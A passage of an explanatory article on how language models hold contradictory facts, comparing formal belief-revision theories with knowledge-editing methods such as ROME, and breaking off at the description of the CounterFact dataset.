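# Knowledge Editing, Belief Revision and Contradictory Facts in Language Models

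## What it means for a language model to hold contradictory facts

Knowledge editing means changing particular facts in a language model after training, usually because they were wrong or are out of date. Models learn facts from texts that disagree with each other, so a model can end up with incompatible answers to the same question even if no one edits it. Belief revision, an older subject in philosophy and logic, concerns how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them.

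*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on two short biographies of an invented person, Niels Cavalli. Both give the same date of birth, birthplace and employer, but in one Cavalli studied economics at the University of Ukopnwm, and in the other finance at the University of Ohfgrgr. The universities are also invented, and their names are random letters so that nothing from earlier training could interfere. The model then receives the opening of the biography, up to the words "led them to University of", and has to continue. The prompt does not mention that there are two biographies or indicate which to trust.

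### From a prompt to a next word

A language model computes a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current models do this with a transformer, a type of neural network whose workings Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and a layer changes it only by adding to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling step,

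*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(*h*′ₗ)

where *h*ₗ is the stream after layer *l*, and *h*′ₗ is the stream once the attention output has joined it.

Attention heads, which make the first addition, carry information between positions. Each head compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mix of their information to the current position. Without attention, information about the name in the Cavalli prompt could not reach the last position, at the word "of", some thirty words later. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, or feedforward layers) work on one position at a time. Ferrando and colleagues describe an influential interpretation in which an MLP layer works like a key-value memory. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream (the key) and adds a fixed vector (the value) in proportion to its response. For example, a neuron that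 responds to a pattern for "Niels Cavalli" might add a vector that favours "Uk".

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final stream by the unembedding matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total, so only the differences between scores matter. Suppose "Uk" scores 0.2 higher than "Oh" and no other token comes close. The probabilities are then about 55 and 45 percent. The software running the model picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again. After "Uk", the rest of "Ukopnwm" is very likely to follow, and a reader of the finished sentence cannot tell that "Oh" was nearly as likely.

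### Weights, activations and finetuning

A model's weights are the numbers in its matrices, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers it computes from those weights for a particular prompt. A fact that outlasts a conversation must be stored in the weights, unless an outside store supplies it again. If the model registers a contradiction, that must show in its activations while it is answering.

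During training, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual token slightly more probable. Finetuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and it can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of finetuning that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to some of the matrices. It replaces a matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 addition has only 65,536 trainable numbers. Removing *BA* restores the original model exactly.

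Neither procedure checks a new text against what the weights already support. Training on either Cavalli biography raises the probability of the university it names and, since probabilities sum to one, lowers the probability of the other. If both biographies appear equally often, the model does best in training by splitting its probability evenly between Ukopnwm and Ohfgrgr. An even split is also the best prediction when a text can continue in two equally common ways that don't contradict each other.

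### Stored facts and edits

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Niels Cavalli, studied at, University of Ukopnwm). A stored fact is such an association that the model learned in training and can recall when the prompt does not supply it. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a model should complete with "German".

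The word "stored" is misleading here because it suggests a single place. Hochman and colleagues took 2,000 such prompts for each of two models with eight billion parameters and looked for sets of layers that were just enough to process the subject's name, so that no layer could be dropped. Most facts needed several layers. The average path had about six steps in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial embedding, and often skipped layers in between. For roughly four facts in five, a second, deeper path could do the same work. It is still unclear whether models normally use these alternative paths or do so only when an experimenter forces them to. Either way, the weights have no single slot for Cavalli's university where a second university would have to replace the first.

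An edit is a deliberate change meant to make a model give a new object for a given subject and relation. The object the model gave before is the original answer, and the object the edit is meant to install is the new answer. An edit targets a triple, but people can ask about that triple in different words, and an edit can work for one wording and fail for another. For this reason, the survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) lists editing among the causes of contradiction inside a model. After an edit from Ukopnwm to Ohfgrgr, a model might complete the biography with the new answer but still give the original answer when someone asks for Cavalli's alma mater.

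### Three kinds of conflict

In the same survey's classification, which is the usual one, a context-memory conflict is a contradiction between text in the prompt and a stored fact. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, study it with prompts that assert that the capital of Poland is London and then ask what the capital is. No general rule determines whether a model should follow the prompt or the stored fact. Argentina were men's football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match should accept a prompt that reports the result, but it should not accept a planted falsehood. Instructions also affect which one a model follows. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a false statement along with a question. When the prompt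 told them to rely only on the document, they followed it almost every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, they followed the document between 6 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the model.

An inter-context conflict is a contradiction between two passages in the prompt, such as two retrieved web pages. The term can be confusing when applied to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, because an agent's "memory" often consists of saved notes that the software pastes into the prompt when they seem relevant. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) examines conflicts between such notes and an agent's written procedures, and rightly classifies them as inter-context conflicts, since both reach the model as text.

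The Cavalli case is an intra-memory conflict because both answers are in the weights. Xu and colleagues define this kind of conflict by behaviour, as different responses to questions that mean the same thing, and so count random token sampling among its causes. Pham and colleagues define it by content, as inconsistent information about one subject within the weights. A model that has learned nothing about Cavalli may well name a different university each time by chance, without holding any inconsistent information. Conversely, one that has learned both biographies may name Ukopnwm however the question is phrased, so the conflict would not show in its behaviour. The definition by content is better for studying edits, because an edit can stop a model from giving its original answer without removing that answer from the weights.

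### Four capacities

A system that dealt well with Cavalli would need four capacities, any of which it might have without the others.

1. Keeping both answers: the weights still support Ukopnwm and Ohfgrgr, so that some prompt or intervention can bring out either.
2. Marking that they contradict: the model's state differs between Cavalli and a person about whom the biographies agree, and differs because of the contradiction.
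3. Remembering source and date: which biography gave which university, when, and perhaps how far to trust it.
4. Acting on the conflict: withholding an answer, asking which biography to rely on, or reporting that there are two.

An unresolved conflict, in the sense relevant to the rest of the subject, requires the first two together. The model keeps both answers and marks them as contradictory, without adopting or dropping either.

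A model can retain both statements about Cavalli without marking them as contradictory. The 55 to 45 split doesn't show that it has marked a conflict, because a model could produce the same numbers for somebody who took one degree at each university, or for somebody about whom it has only a weak basis for choosing between two candidates. The statements contradict each other only if each biography names the one place where Cavalli studied. That assumption is less safe for universities than for birthplaces, since people can attend more than one university. To mark the conflict, the model would have to apply the assumption to both answers at once, and next-token training gives it no direct reason to do so. A prompt can elicit either association without the model comparing it with the other.

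Finetuning changes a model's weights but does not keep the documents themselves, so the model retains a claim's source and date only if it learned them too. Dates can resolve a contradiction. "Argentina are world champions" and "Spain are world champions" contradict each other as written, but both are true once the years are added. A model that had marked these claims as contradictory but lost their dates would have no way to resolve the contradiction.

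### Reading a model's internal state

Three techniques supply most of the evidence about what goes on between prompt and answer.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether the person in the prompt has one recorded university or two that conflict. Researchers then test it on people outside its training set. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, although careful researchers also train the probe on random labels to check that it hasn't just learned the task itself.

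The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a ranking of tokens at that layer, which researchers can use to find where "Uk" starts to rank above "Oh". The method is less reliable in early layers, and in some models little of its output makes sense.

Activation patching is an intervention in which the researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an activation, then runs the model on a second prompt with the saved activation replacing the original one. If the answer changes, the patched component has a causal influence on it. In an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, swapping one MLP output changes the answer from "Italy" to "France". Other components sometimes compensate for the swap and hide its effect.

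An observer can sometimes read more from a model's internal states than the model reports. If a probe separated Cavalli from people with consistent biographies almost perfectly, the researcher would have a signal of the conflict, but the model might still write "Ukopnwm" with no hint of doubt. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows a correlation and gives no evidence that the model uses the information for its predictions. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a probe's accuracy at finding correct answers differed by 40 percent from the accuracy of the same model's written answers. Similarly, *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which logit lens readouts contained facts that the model had been instructed not to reveal.

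Patching could show that a conflict signal has an effect, but the effect might only be to tip the choice towards one university. The fourth capacity, acting on the conflict, requires the signal to make the model withhold an answer, ask about the conflict or report it, and to do so for Cavalli but not for everyone. A model finetuned to say after every question that sources differ would pass a careless test without registering any contradictions.

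### The word "belief"

Writers on language models differ in how they use the word "belief". *MillStone* (2025), a study of how open-minded models are, puts "beliefs" in quotation marks, while Jeripity Venkata writes of a model's trained belief without them. The word is useful because a single completion shows so little. A model that writes "Ohfgrgr" at the end of one sentence may still list Cavalli among the graduates of Ukopnwm, and it would be odd to credit it with a settled view. Saying that a model believes a claim means that it behaves as if the claim were true across many kinds of question. This does not imply that the model has experiences, feels convinced, is consistent, or stores a sentence stating the claim in its weights. In this usage, a model can fall between believing and not believing a claim, and that may be the most accurate description of it after a partly successful edit.

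## What formal theories of belief do with a contradiction

Between the 1970s and the 1990s, philosophers and computer scientists developed several formal theories of how beliefs should change, with ideal reasoners and databases in mind. No language model is designed to follow these theories, although researchers have since tested models against some of them. The theories define a state of belief differently, and the definition determines whether that state can contain an unresolved conflict.

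Three sentences about Cavalli are enough to compare the theories. Let *u* stand for "Cavalli studied at Ukopnwm", *o* for "Cavalli studied at Ohfgrgr", and *s* for "Cavalli did not study at both". Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. The sign ¬ means "not".

### The AGM theory

The dominant theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). A reasoner's state is a belief set *K*, a set of sentences closed under logical consequence, meaning that whatever follows from sentences in the set is also in the set. Someone who believes *u* and *s* therefore also believes ¬*o*. No real person has drawn every consequence of her beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives Isaac Levi's answer, that a belief set contains what a person is committed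 to believing, whether or not she has noticed.

A belief set can change in three ways:

- Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds *p* and everything that then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, removes enough for *K* no longer to imply *p*, and adds nothing.
- Revision, *K* * *p*, adds *p* and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two:

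*K* * *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

Suppose a reasoner has read the first biography and believes *u* and *s*, and now accepts *o* from the second. She first has to contract by ¬*o*. Since *u* and *s* together imply ¬*o*, she must give up at least one of them. If she gives up *u*, she believes that Cavalli studied at Ohfgrgr and not at Ukopnwm. If she gives up *s*, she believes that he attended both. She could also give up both *u* and *s*, and believe that he studied at Ohfgrgr while leaving open whether he studied elsewhere.

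Logic alone does not determine which belief to give up. In partial meet contraction, AGM's standard method, the reasoner takes the largest subsets of *K* that do not imply the unwanted sentence, selects the best of them, and keeps only the sentences that all the selected subsets share. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. Laws of nature usually rank above single facts because they explain more. If the reasoner is surer that people like Cavalli attend one university than she is of the first biography, she gives up *u*.

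Eight postulates set the limits within which any such method should stay. The first six are the basic ones.

1. Closure: the revised set is again closed under logic.
2. Success: the new sentence is in the revised set.
3. Inclusion: the revised set contains nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs together with the new sentence.
4. Vacuity: if the new sentence does not contradict the old beliefs, the reasoner keeps them all and revision is plain expansion.
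5. Consistency: the revised set is consistent, unless the new sentence contradicts itself.
6. Extensionality: logically equivalent sentences have the same effect.
7. Superexpansion: revising by "*p* and *q*" gives nothing beyond what comes from revising by *p* and then adding *q*.
8. Subexpansion: if *q* is compatible with the result of revising by *p*, then revising by "*p* and *q*" gives everything that comes from revising by *p* and then adding *q*.

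A theorem establishes that a revision operation satisfies the first six postulates exactly when the Levi identity yields it from some partial meet contraction. It also satisfies the last two when the contraction's selection follows a transitive ranking, such as entrenchment.

The AGM postulates don't guarantee minimal change, although people often summarise AGM as a theory of it. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, point out that the postulates don't seem to require a reasoner to keep old beliefs when the new sentence contradicts them. In an extreme case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reasoner would satisfy the postulates even if she responded to any contradiction by discarding all her old beliefs, including unrelated ones, and keeping only the new sentence and its consequences.

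### Why AGM has no state for an unresolved conflict

Revision produces a consistent set by construction, unless the input *p* contradicts itself. After the contraction step, *K* no longer implies ¬*p*, so adding *p* cannot create a contradiction.

Expansion can introduce a contradiction, which makes a belief set useless. Suppose a closed set contains both *u* and ¬*u*, and let *r* be any other sentence, such as "London is the capital of Poland". The sentence "*u* or *r*" follows from *u*, and *r* follows from "*u* or *r*" and ¬*u*. Since *r* could be any sentence, the set contains every sentence in the language. There is therefore only one inconsistent belief set, and a reasoner with contradictory beliefs about Cavalli would be in the same state as one with contradictory beliefs about Poland. Neither could recover, because nothing in the set indicates which sentences caused the contradiction.

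AGM has two ways to come close to recording a contradiction. One is suspended judgement, where a belief set can contain "*u* or *o*" without containing either *u* or *o*. But a reasoner could reach the same state without reading any biography, if a friend told her that Cavalli went to one of the two universities and couldn't remember which. The belief set therefore preserves the candidates but doesn't record that there was a clash.

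The other way is to store reports. "The first biography names Ukopnwm" and "the second biography names Ohfgrgr" are compatible even if *u* and *o* are not, so a closed set can hold both reports and the conclusion that at least one biography is wrong. This is probably the best defence of AGM here, but someone has to supply the reports as inputs because revision does not generate them. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, explains that revising by *p* adds *p* and its consequences but no sentence recording that the reasoner was informed of *p*. Traditional AGM also leaves out beliefs about the reasoner's own beliefs, so it cannot represent the belief "I hold two answers on this".

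*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) lists as one of AGM's limitations that it has no internal way to mark where a belief came from. An example about Cleopatra shows the problem. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child. Later, a reliable source tells the reader that Cleopatra did have a child. AGM's recovery postulate requires that removing a belief and adding it back restores the original set, so the reader must again believe that she had a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for them was the novel. *Revisable Justified Belief* (Baltag, Renne and Smets, 2015) attaches explicit reasons to beliefs within an AGM-type theory, but still assumes that incoming information is completely trustworthy.

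### Two standard objections

The most common objection to AGM is to its success postulate, which says that the new sentence must always be accepted, no matter how doubtful it is or how well supported the beliefs against it are. *A semantic approach to non-prioritized belief revision* (2021) objects that people do not blindly believe everything they hear, so a theory of how they actually revise their beliefs should not assume that they do.

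Freund and Lehmann defend AGM by replying that the theory applies only after the reasoner has found some good reason to prefer the new sentence. They agree that always preferring it would be a bad policy. Other logicians have made the decision whether to accept the new sentence part of the theory. In credibility-limited revision, which Hansson, Fermé and colleagues studied in *Credibility limited revision* (2001), the reasoner revises only by sentences she counts as credible and otherwise changes nothing. Booth and Varzinczak developed the approach further in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026). In selective revision, she may accept only part of what she hears. These replies answer the objection, but they don't let the reasoner leave a conflict unresolved, since rejecting the second biography settles the matter as completely as accepting it.

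Critics also object that AGM gives little guidance on repeated revision. Its postulates compare different revisions of one belief set but hardly constrain what happens when a reasoner revises the result again. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl published four further postulates for this case. One requires that when a second input contradicts the first, the reasoner end up with the beliefs she would have had from the second input alone. If she reads in one biography that Cavalli's only university was Ukopnwm, and then in another that it was Ohfgrgr, the first claim must have no effect on her final beliefs.

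Freund and Lehmann had already proved that this postulate, as first stated, is inconsistent with AGM. Their proof uses the collapse described above, in which revising any belief set by a self-contradictory sentence produces the same inconsistent set. When that set is then revised by a trivial truth, the postulate requires the original beliefs to return. But this second revision has only one result, so it cannot restore every original belief set.

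The usual reply is to give the reasoner an ordering of possible situations by plausibility in addition to her belief set. Each input changes both, so an earlier input can affect later revisions even if none of her current beliefs reflects it. Logicians have proposed many rules for changing the ordering and disagree widely about which are adequate. Almeida and Casals report a classification by Eduardo Fermé and Sven Ove Hansson that sorts the rules by how much of the reasoner's history they keep. Some ignore how she reached her current beliefs, most keep partial information, and a few keep the full history of inputs, which she would need to recover what both biographies said.

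### Theories that can hold both answers

A formal theory can accommodate a contradiction if it drops the requirement of closure. A belief base is a set of sentences that a reasoner holds independently, without their consequences. The base {*u*, ¬*u*} differs from a base with a contradiction about Poland, and adding *s* or Cavalli's birthday to either produces another base. Bases also avoid the Cleopatra problem, because the son and the daughter are separate entries and neither returns automatically once removed.

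With belief bases, a reasoner can revise in either order. She can remove ¬*p* and then add *p*, as in AGM, or she can add *p* first, at which point she believes both, and then remove ¬*p*. The second order doesn't work with AGM's closed sets, because a closed set that contains both *p* and ¬*p* contains every sentence. Another operation, consolidation, makes an inconsistent base consistent by removing its more dispensable members.

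A belief base is only a list, though, and doesn't mark contradictions. The base {*u*, *o*, *s*} has no entry recording that the three clash, so a reasoner has to search for jointly inconsistent sets of entries to find the contradiction.

Truth maintenance systems, programs that keep records for an automated reasoner, store the result of that search. Jon Doyle introduced the first in 1979. As Almeida and Casals describe it, the program keeps a node for each statement, labels it "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed), and records the justifications that link it to others. When a contradiction arises, the program follows the justifications back to the assumptions responsible and withdraws one of them, leaving unrelated beliefs alone. The statements labelled "in" must always be consistent, so the program can store both of Cavalli's universities but cannot label both "in".

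*An Assumption-based TMS* (Johan de Kleer, 1986) removed that restriction. De Kleer's system labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. He illustrates it with letters, but the Cavalli case fits the same pattern. Let A be the assumption that the first biography is accurate and B the assumption that the second is.

- "Studied at Ukopnwm" has the label {A}.
- "Studied at Ohfgrgr" has the label {B}.
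- "Studied both economics and finance" has the label {A, B}, since each biography gives one subject.
- Cavalli's date of birth has two labels, {A} and {B}, because both biographies give it.

Now someone adds the rule that Cavalli did not study at both universities. The system records {A, B} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot hold together, and removes it from every label. The statement about economics and finance loses its only support. The statements about each university remain, each under its own assumption, and the date of birth remains supported whichever biography is wrong.

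De Kleer defends working with an inconsistent database on practical grounds. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, but few programs would derive everything, and conclusions from unaffected data remain useful. He needed the system for finding faults in electronic circuits. The assumptions there are that each component works, and a clash between a predicted and a measured voltage shows that some component in a certain set is faulty. The best next measurement is the one that reveals most about the assumptions still in doubt. For Cavalli, the equivalent would be to consult the university's register. Maintaining the labels can take a lot of computation, since *n* assumptions have 2ⁿ possible subsets. The system also finds only those contradictions that its rules define. Some software now puts a constraint solver around a language model to do similar bookkeeping.

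Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic takes a simpler approach. Belnap imagined a computer that answers questions from what several sources have told it. As Ponse and van der Zwaag (2007) describe it, the computer replies "both" if at least one source has asserted a statement and at least one has denied it, and "none" if no source has done either. The other two values are "true", for statements that sources have only asserted, and "false", for statements they have only denied. The values are ordered by amount of information, with "none" at the bottom, "true" and "false" in the middle, and "both" at the top. Having no information about Cavalli's university and having contradictory information about it are therefore at opposite ends of the order.

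The logic also keeps a contradiction from spreading. Suppose *u* has the value "both" and *r*, about the capital of Poland, has the value "false". The sources have asserted *u*, so "*u* or *r*" counts as asserted. They have also denied *u*, so ¬*u* counts as asserted. In classical logic *r* would follow from these two, but here *r* is still only false, so the inference fails. But the value "both" doesn't record how many sources are on each side, or their names and dates. Assigning it also depends on someone having treated the second biography as a denial of *u*. Without *s*, the computer only has the information that Cavalli studied at two universities.

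### Corrections and changes in the world

AGM covers cases in which a reasoner learns more about a world that has stayed the same. If the world has changed, the right response can be different, and logicians call it update. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reasoner knows that a table has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If she learns that there is a book on the table, she should conclude that there is no magazine. But if she learns that somebody has since put a book there, she should not conclude this, since the magazine may have been there all along.

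A correction to Cavalli's biography calls for revision, but Spain's victory over Argentina in the 2026 final calls for update, because the belief that Argentina were champions had been true. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, argue that the distinction depends on whether the sentences are static, and that the usual contrast between static and changing worlds is misleading. "The block is on the table" can change from true to false, but adding "at time 0" fixes its truth value. They show that once every sentence has a time attached, update meets every requirement of AGM revision except that plausibility be totally ordered, which some versions of revision also drop.

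The (subject, relation, object) notation for stored facts does not record when a fact is true. It therefore represents an edit that corrects an error and an edit that reports a change in the same way, although a model should treat the original answer as false after a correction and as true of the past after a change.

### What a single probability leaves out

Bayesian theories replace the belief set with probabilities. On learning a sentence *e*, the reasoner changes her probability for any sentence *x* to

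P′(*x*) = P(*x* and *e*) / P(*e*)

The probabilities of contradictory answers can't sum to more than one, so a Bayesian agent can't be certain of both. It also can't learn them as certainties one after the other. Conditioning on *u* gives ¬*u* a probability of zero, and conditioning on ¬*u* would then require dividing by zero.

She can avoid this problem by conditioning on the reports. Suppose she starts at 50 percent for each university, knows that one of them is right, and assumes that each biography has an independent 90 percent chance of being correct. The first biography raises her probability for Ukopnwm to 90 percent, and the second returns it to 50. Someone who saw only the final figure could not tell that she had read anything. The disagreement appears elsewhere in her calculation, because before reading the biographies she would have given them only an 18 percent chance of disagreeing.

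The same loss occurs if she has many texts and wants to predict which university the next one will name. A standard tool is the Dirichlet distribution, which represents what she has learned as one count for each possible answer. The predicted probability of an answer is its count divided by the total, and each new text adds one to the count for the answer it gives. Counts of (1, 1) mean that she has seen no texts and considers every possible proportion of texts naming Ukopnwm equally likely. After she has seen 500 texts for each university, the counts are (501, 501).

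| | Counts (1, 1) | Counts (501, 501) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of Ukopnwm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Range that contains the true share with 95 percent probability | 0.025 to 0.975 | 0.469 to 0.531 |
| Prediction after one more text names Ukopnwm | 0.667 | 0.5005 |
| Prediction after ten more texts name it | 0.917 | 0.505 |
| Chance that the next two texts both name it | 0.333 | 0.250 |

Ignorance and strong, balanced evidence give the same prediction for the next text, but they differ in their counts and in their predictions about several texts together. The counts alone do not identify a contradiction. For a coin, (501, 501) is good evidence that the coin is fair, and no two tosses contradict each other. The counts represent a conflict about Cavalli only when combined with *s*.

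A language model's next-word distribution is a prediction of this kind, so an even split between "Uk" and "Oh" is as ambiguous as the 0.5 in the table. Going by the table, a better test would be to add a little evidence to the prompt and measure how far the split moves. The result would still be hard to interpret, because whether a model follows a prompt also depends on things unrelated to how much the model has learned, such as the prompt's instructions.

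The argument applies only to the split between the two answers. The rest of the vocabulary might get slightly different probabilities in the two cases, and the activations that produce the split contain thousands of numbers at every layer and position. Two models, or one model with two prompts, could give each answer 50 percent and still have very different activations. A model's activations could encode something like the counts, or even something like Belnap's "both", without affecting the split. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

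The theories compare as follows on the four capacities.

| Theory | Keeps both answers | Marks the contradiction | Remembers source and date | Acts on the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGM belief set | No | No | Only as separate beliefs about reports | Resolves it at once |
| Belief base | Yes | Only after a search | Only as separate entries | Can remove entries to restore consistency |
| Doyle's truth maintenance system | Stores both, believes one at most | Yes | Records justifications | Withdraws an assumption |
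| De Kleer's system | Yes | Yes, as a nogood | Records assumptions, which can name sources | Leaves the choice to the program using it |
| Belnap's logic | Yes, as the value "both" | Yes | No | Can report "both" |
| Single probability | Only as a split | No | No | Can hedge |
| Dirichlet counts | Yes, as counts | Only with a rule that one answer is right | No | Can show how much new evidence would matter |

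## The view that a stored fact can be overwritten in the weights

Locate-and-edit methods attempt something like AGM revision with a language model. They find weights that seem to hold a fact and compute a small change that makes the model give a new answer, ideally without affecting anything else it has learned.

Retraining a model to correct one fact about Cavalli would be wasteful, and ordinary finetuning can easily change facts about other people. If MLP layers work as key-value memories, an editor should be able to look up Cavalli's key and write a new value for it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made this case in detail in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They traced where a model recalls facts and derived an update, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), that writes the new fact there. Newer methods perform better than ROME, but they reuse its main ideas and much of its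 algebra.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle", it runs the model three times.

1. Clean run: the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. Corrupted run: they add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle". The model loses most of its information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
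3. Restored run: they add noise again but put back one saved activation, at one token position and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

The indirect effect of the restored activation is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the corrupted run to the restored run. A large effect means this activation alone carries much of the information needed for the answer.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15 of 48, raised it by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer.

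They then restored MLP and attention outputs separately, about ten layers at a time. At the last token of the name, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. When they froze the MLP outputs in their corrupted state, restoring the stream in the lowest layers had little effect, which suggests that those layers influence the answer through the MLPs above them. They concluded that, at the last token of a subject's name, MLPs in the middle layers add what the model has learned about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt.

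### Deriving the ROME update

An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first, together with a nonlinear function, turns the stream into a list of neuron responses, which serves as the key *k*. The second, *W*, multiplies the key to give the value *v* = *Wk* that the layer adds to the stream. ROME changes *W* in a single layer. The derivation uses these symbols:

- *K* is a matrix whose columns are the keys the layer already stores, and *V* contains the corresponding values.
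- *C* = *KK*ᵀ summarises which entries of the keys tend to be large together. Since nobody has a list of all the keys, editors estimate *C* from a sample of Wikipedia text.
- *k*∗ is the key for the subject of the edit.
- *v*∗ is a value that produces the new answer.
- *W*′ is the edited matrix.
- Λ is a vector with one entry for each entry of a value.

To find *k*∗, the editor runs the model on the subject's name after various short random texts and averages the keys at the name's last token. To find *v*∗, the editor keeps the weights fixed and searches for a vector to replace the layer's output at that token, making the new object as probable as possible. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Niels Cavalli is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats Cavalli as the same sort of thing.

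The derivation assumes that training has made *W* the best least-squares fit to the stored pairs, so that it minimises the total squared difference between *WK* and *V*. Such a matrix satisfies

*WC* = *VK*ᵀ

The edited matrix should fit the old pairs as well as possible while meeting the condition *W*′*k*∗ = *v*∗ exactly. The standard technique for minimising under a condition, Lagrange multipliers, adds one term:

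*W*′*C* = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*k*∗ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (*W*′ − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*∗ᵀ. Since *C* is symmetric, multiplying by its inverse gives

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ

To find Λ, multiply both sides by *k*∗ and set the result equal to *v*∗. The product (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗ is a single number, so it is possible to divide by it:

Λ = (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗)

We can check this by substituting Λ into the formula for *W*′ and multiplying by *k*∗. The denominator cancels, leaving *W*′*k*∗ = *Wk*∗ + (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) = *v*∗. The matrix added to *W* is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

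The same formula determines what happens to every other key. The edit changes the value for any key *k* by a multiple of *v*∗ − *Wk*∗, and the multiple is

*s*(*k*) = (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗)

This share is 1 for *k*∗ itself. In an ideal edit, it would also be near 1 for other wordings of the same question and near 0 for unrelated facts.

### A constructed example

Real keys have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the effect. In this invented example, the first entry of a value measures support for linking Cavalli with Ukopnwm, and the second measures support for linking him with Ohfgrgr. Let *C* be the identity matrix, *k*∗ = (1, 0), and *W* the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). The layer's value for *k*∗ is (1, 0), which supports Ukopnwm. The edit should change this value to (0, 1), so Λ = (−1, 1).

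| Key | Share of the change | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt, (1, 0) | 100% | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Paraphrase, (0.8, 0.6) | 80% | (1.4, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Implied fact, (0, 1) | 0% | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The implied fact could be the list of Ukopnwm's graduates, which the model looks up under the university's name. The list's key is orthogonal to Cavalli's, so the edit does not affect it, and the model still includes him in the list. The paraphrase receives most of the change but keeps some support for the original answer. Using these values directly as softmax scores would give the new answer about 55 percent and the original 45.

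The shares depend on *C*. Suppose the two entries of a key tend to be large together, so that *C* has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The paraphrase then receives 50 percent of the change. The implied fact receives minus 50 percent, which strengthens its support for Ukopnwm.

Repeated edits show how closely ROME resembles AGM revision. Suppose an editor changes Cavalli's university to Ohfgrgr and later to a third university, using the same *k*∗ and *C*. If the search for the third university's *v*∗ gives the same result as it would have without the first edit, the two changes add up to the single change from the original answer to the third. The final weights are then the same as if the Ohfgrgr edit had never been made, as Darwiche and Pearl's postulate requires when a second input contradicts the first.

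### How well single edits work

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 edits that each replace a true answer with a false one. An edit counts as effective if the new answer becomes more probable than the original. The dataset also includes paraphrases of each prompt, along with neighbourhood prompts about similar subjects for which the original answer is true. If an edit changes which country Paris is in, for example, the model should still place Marseille in France.

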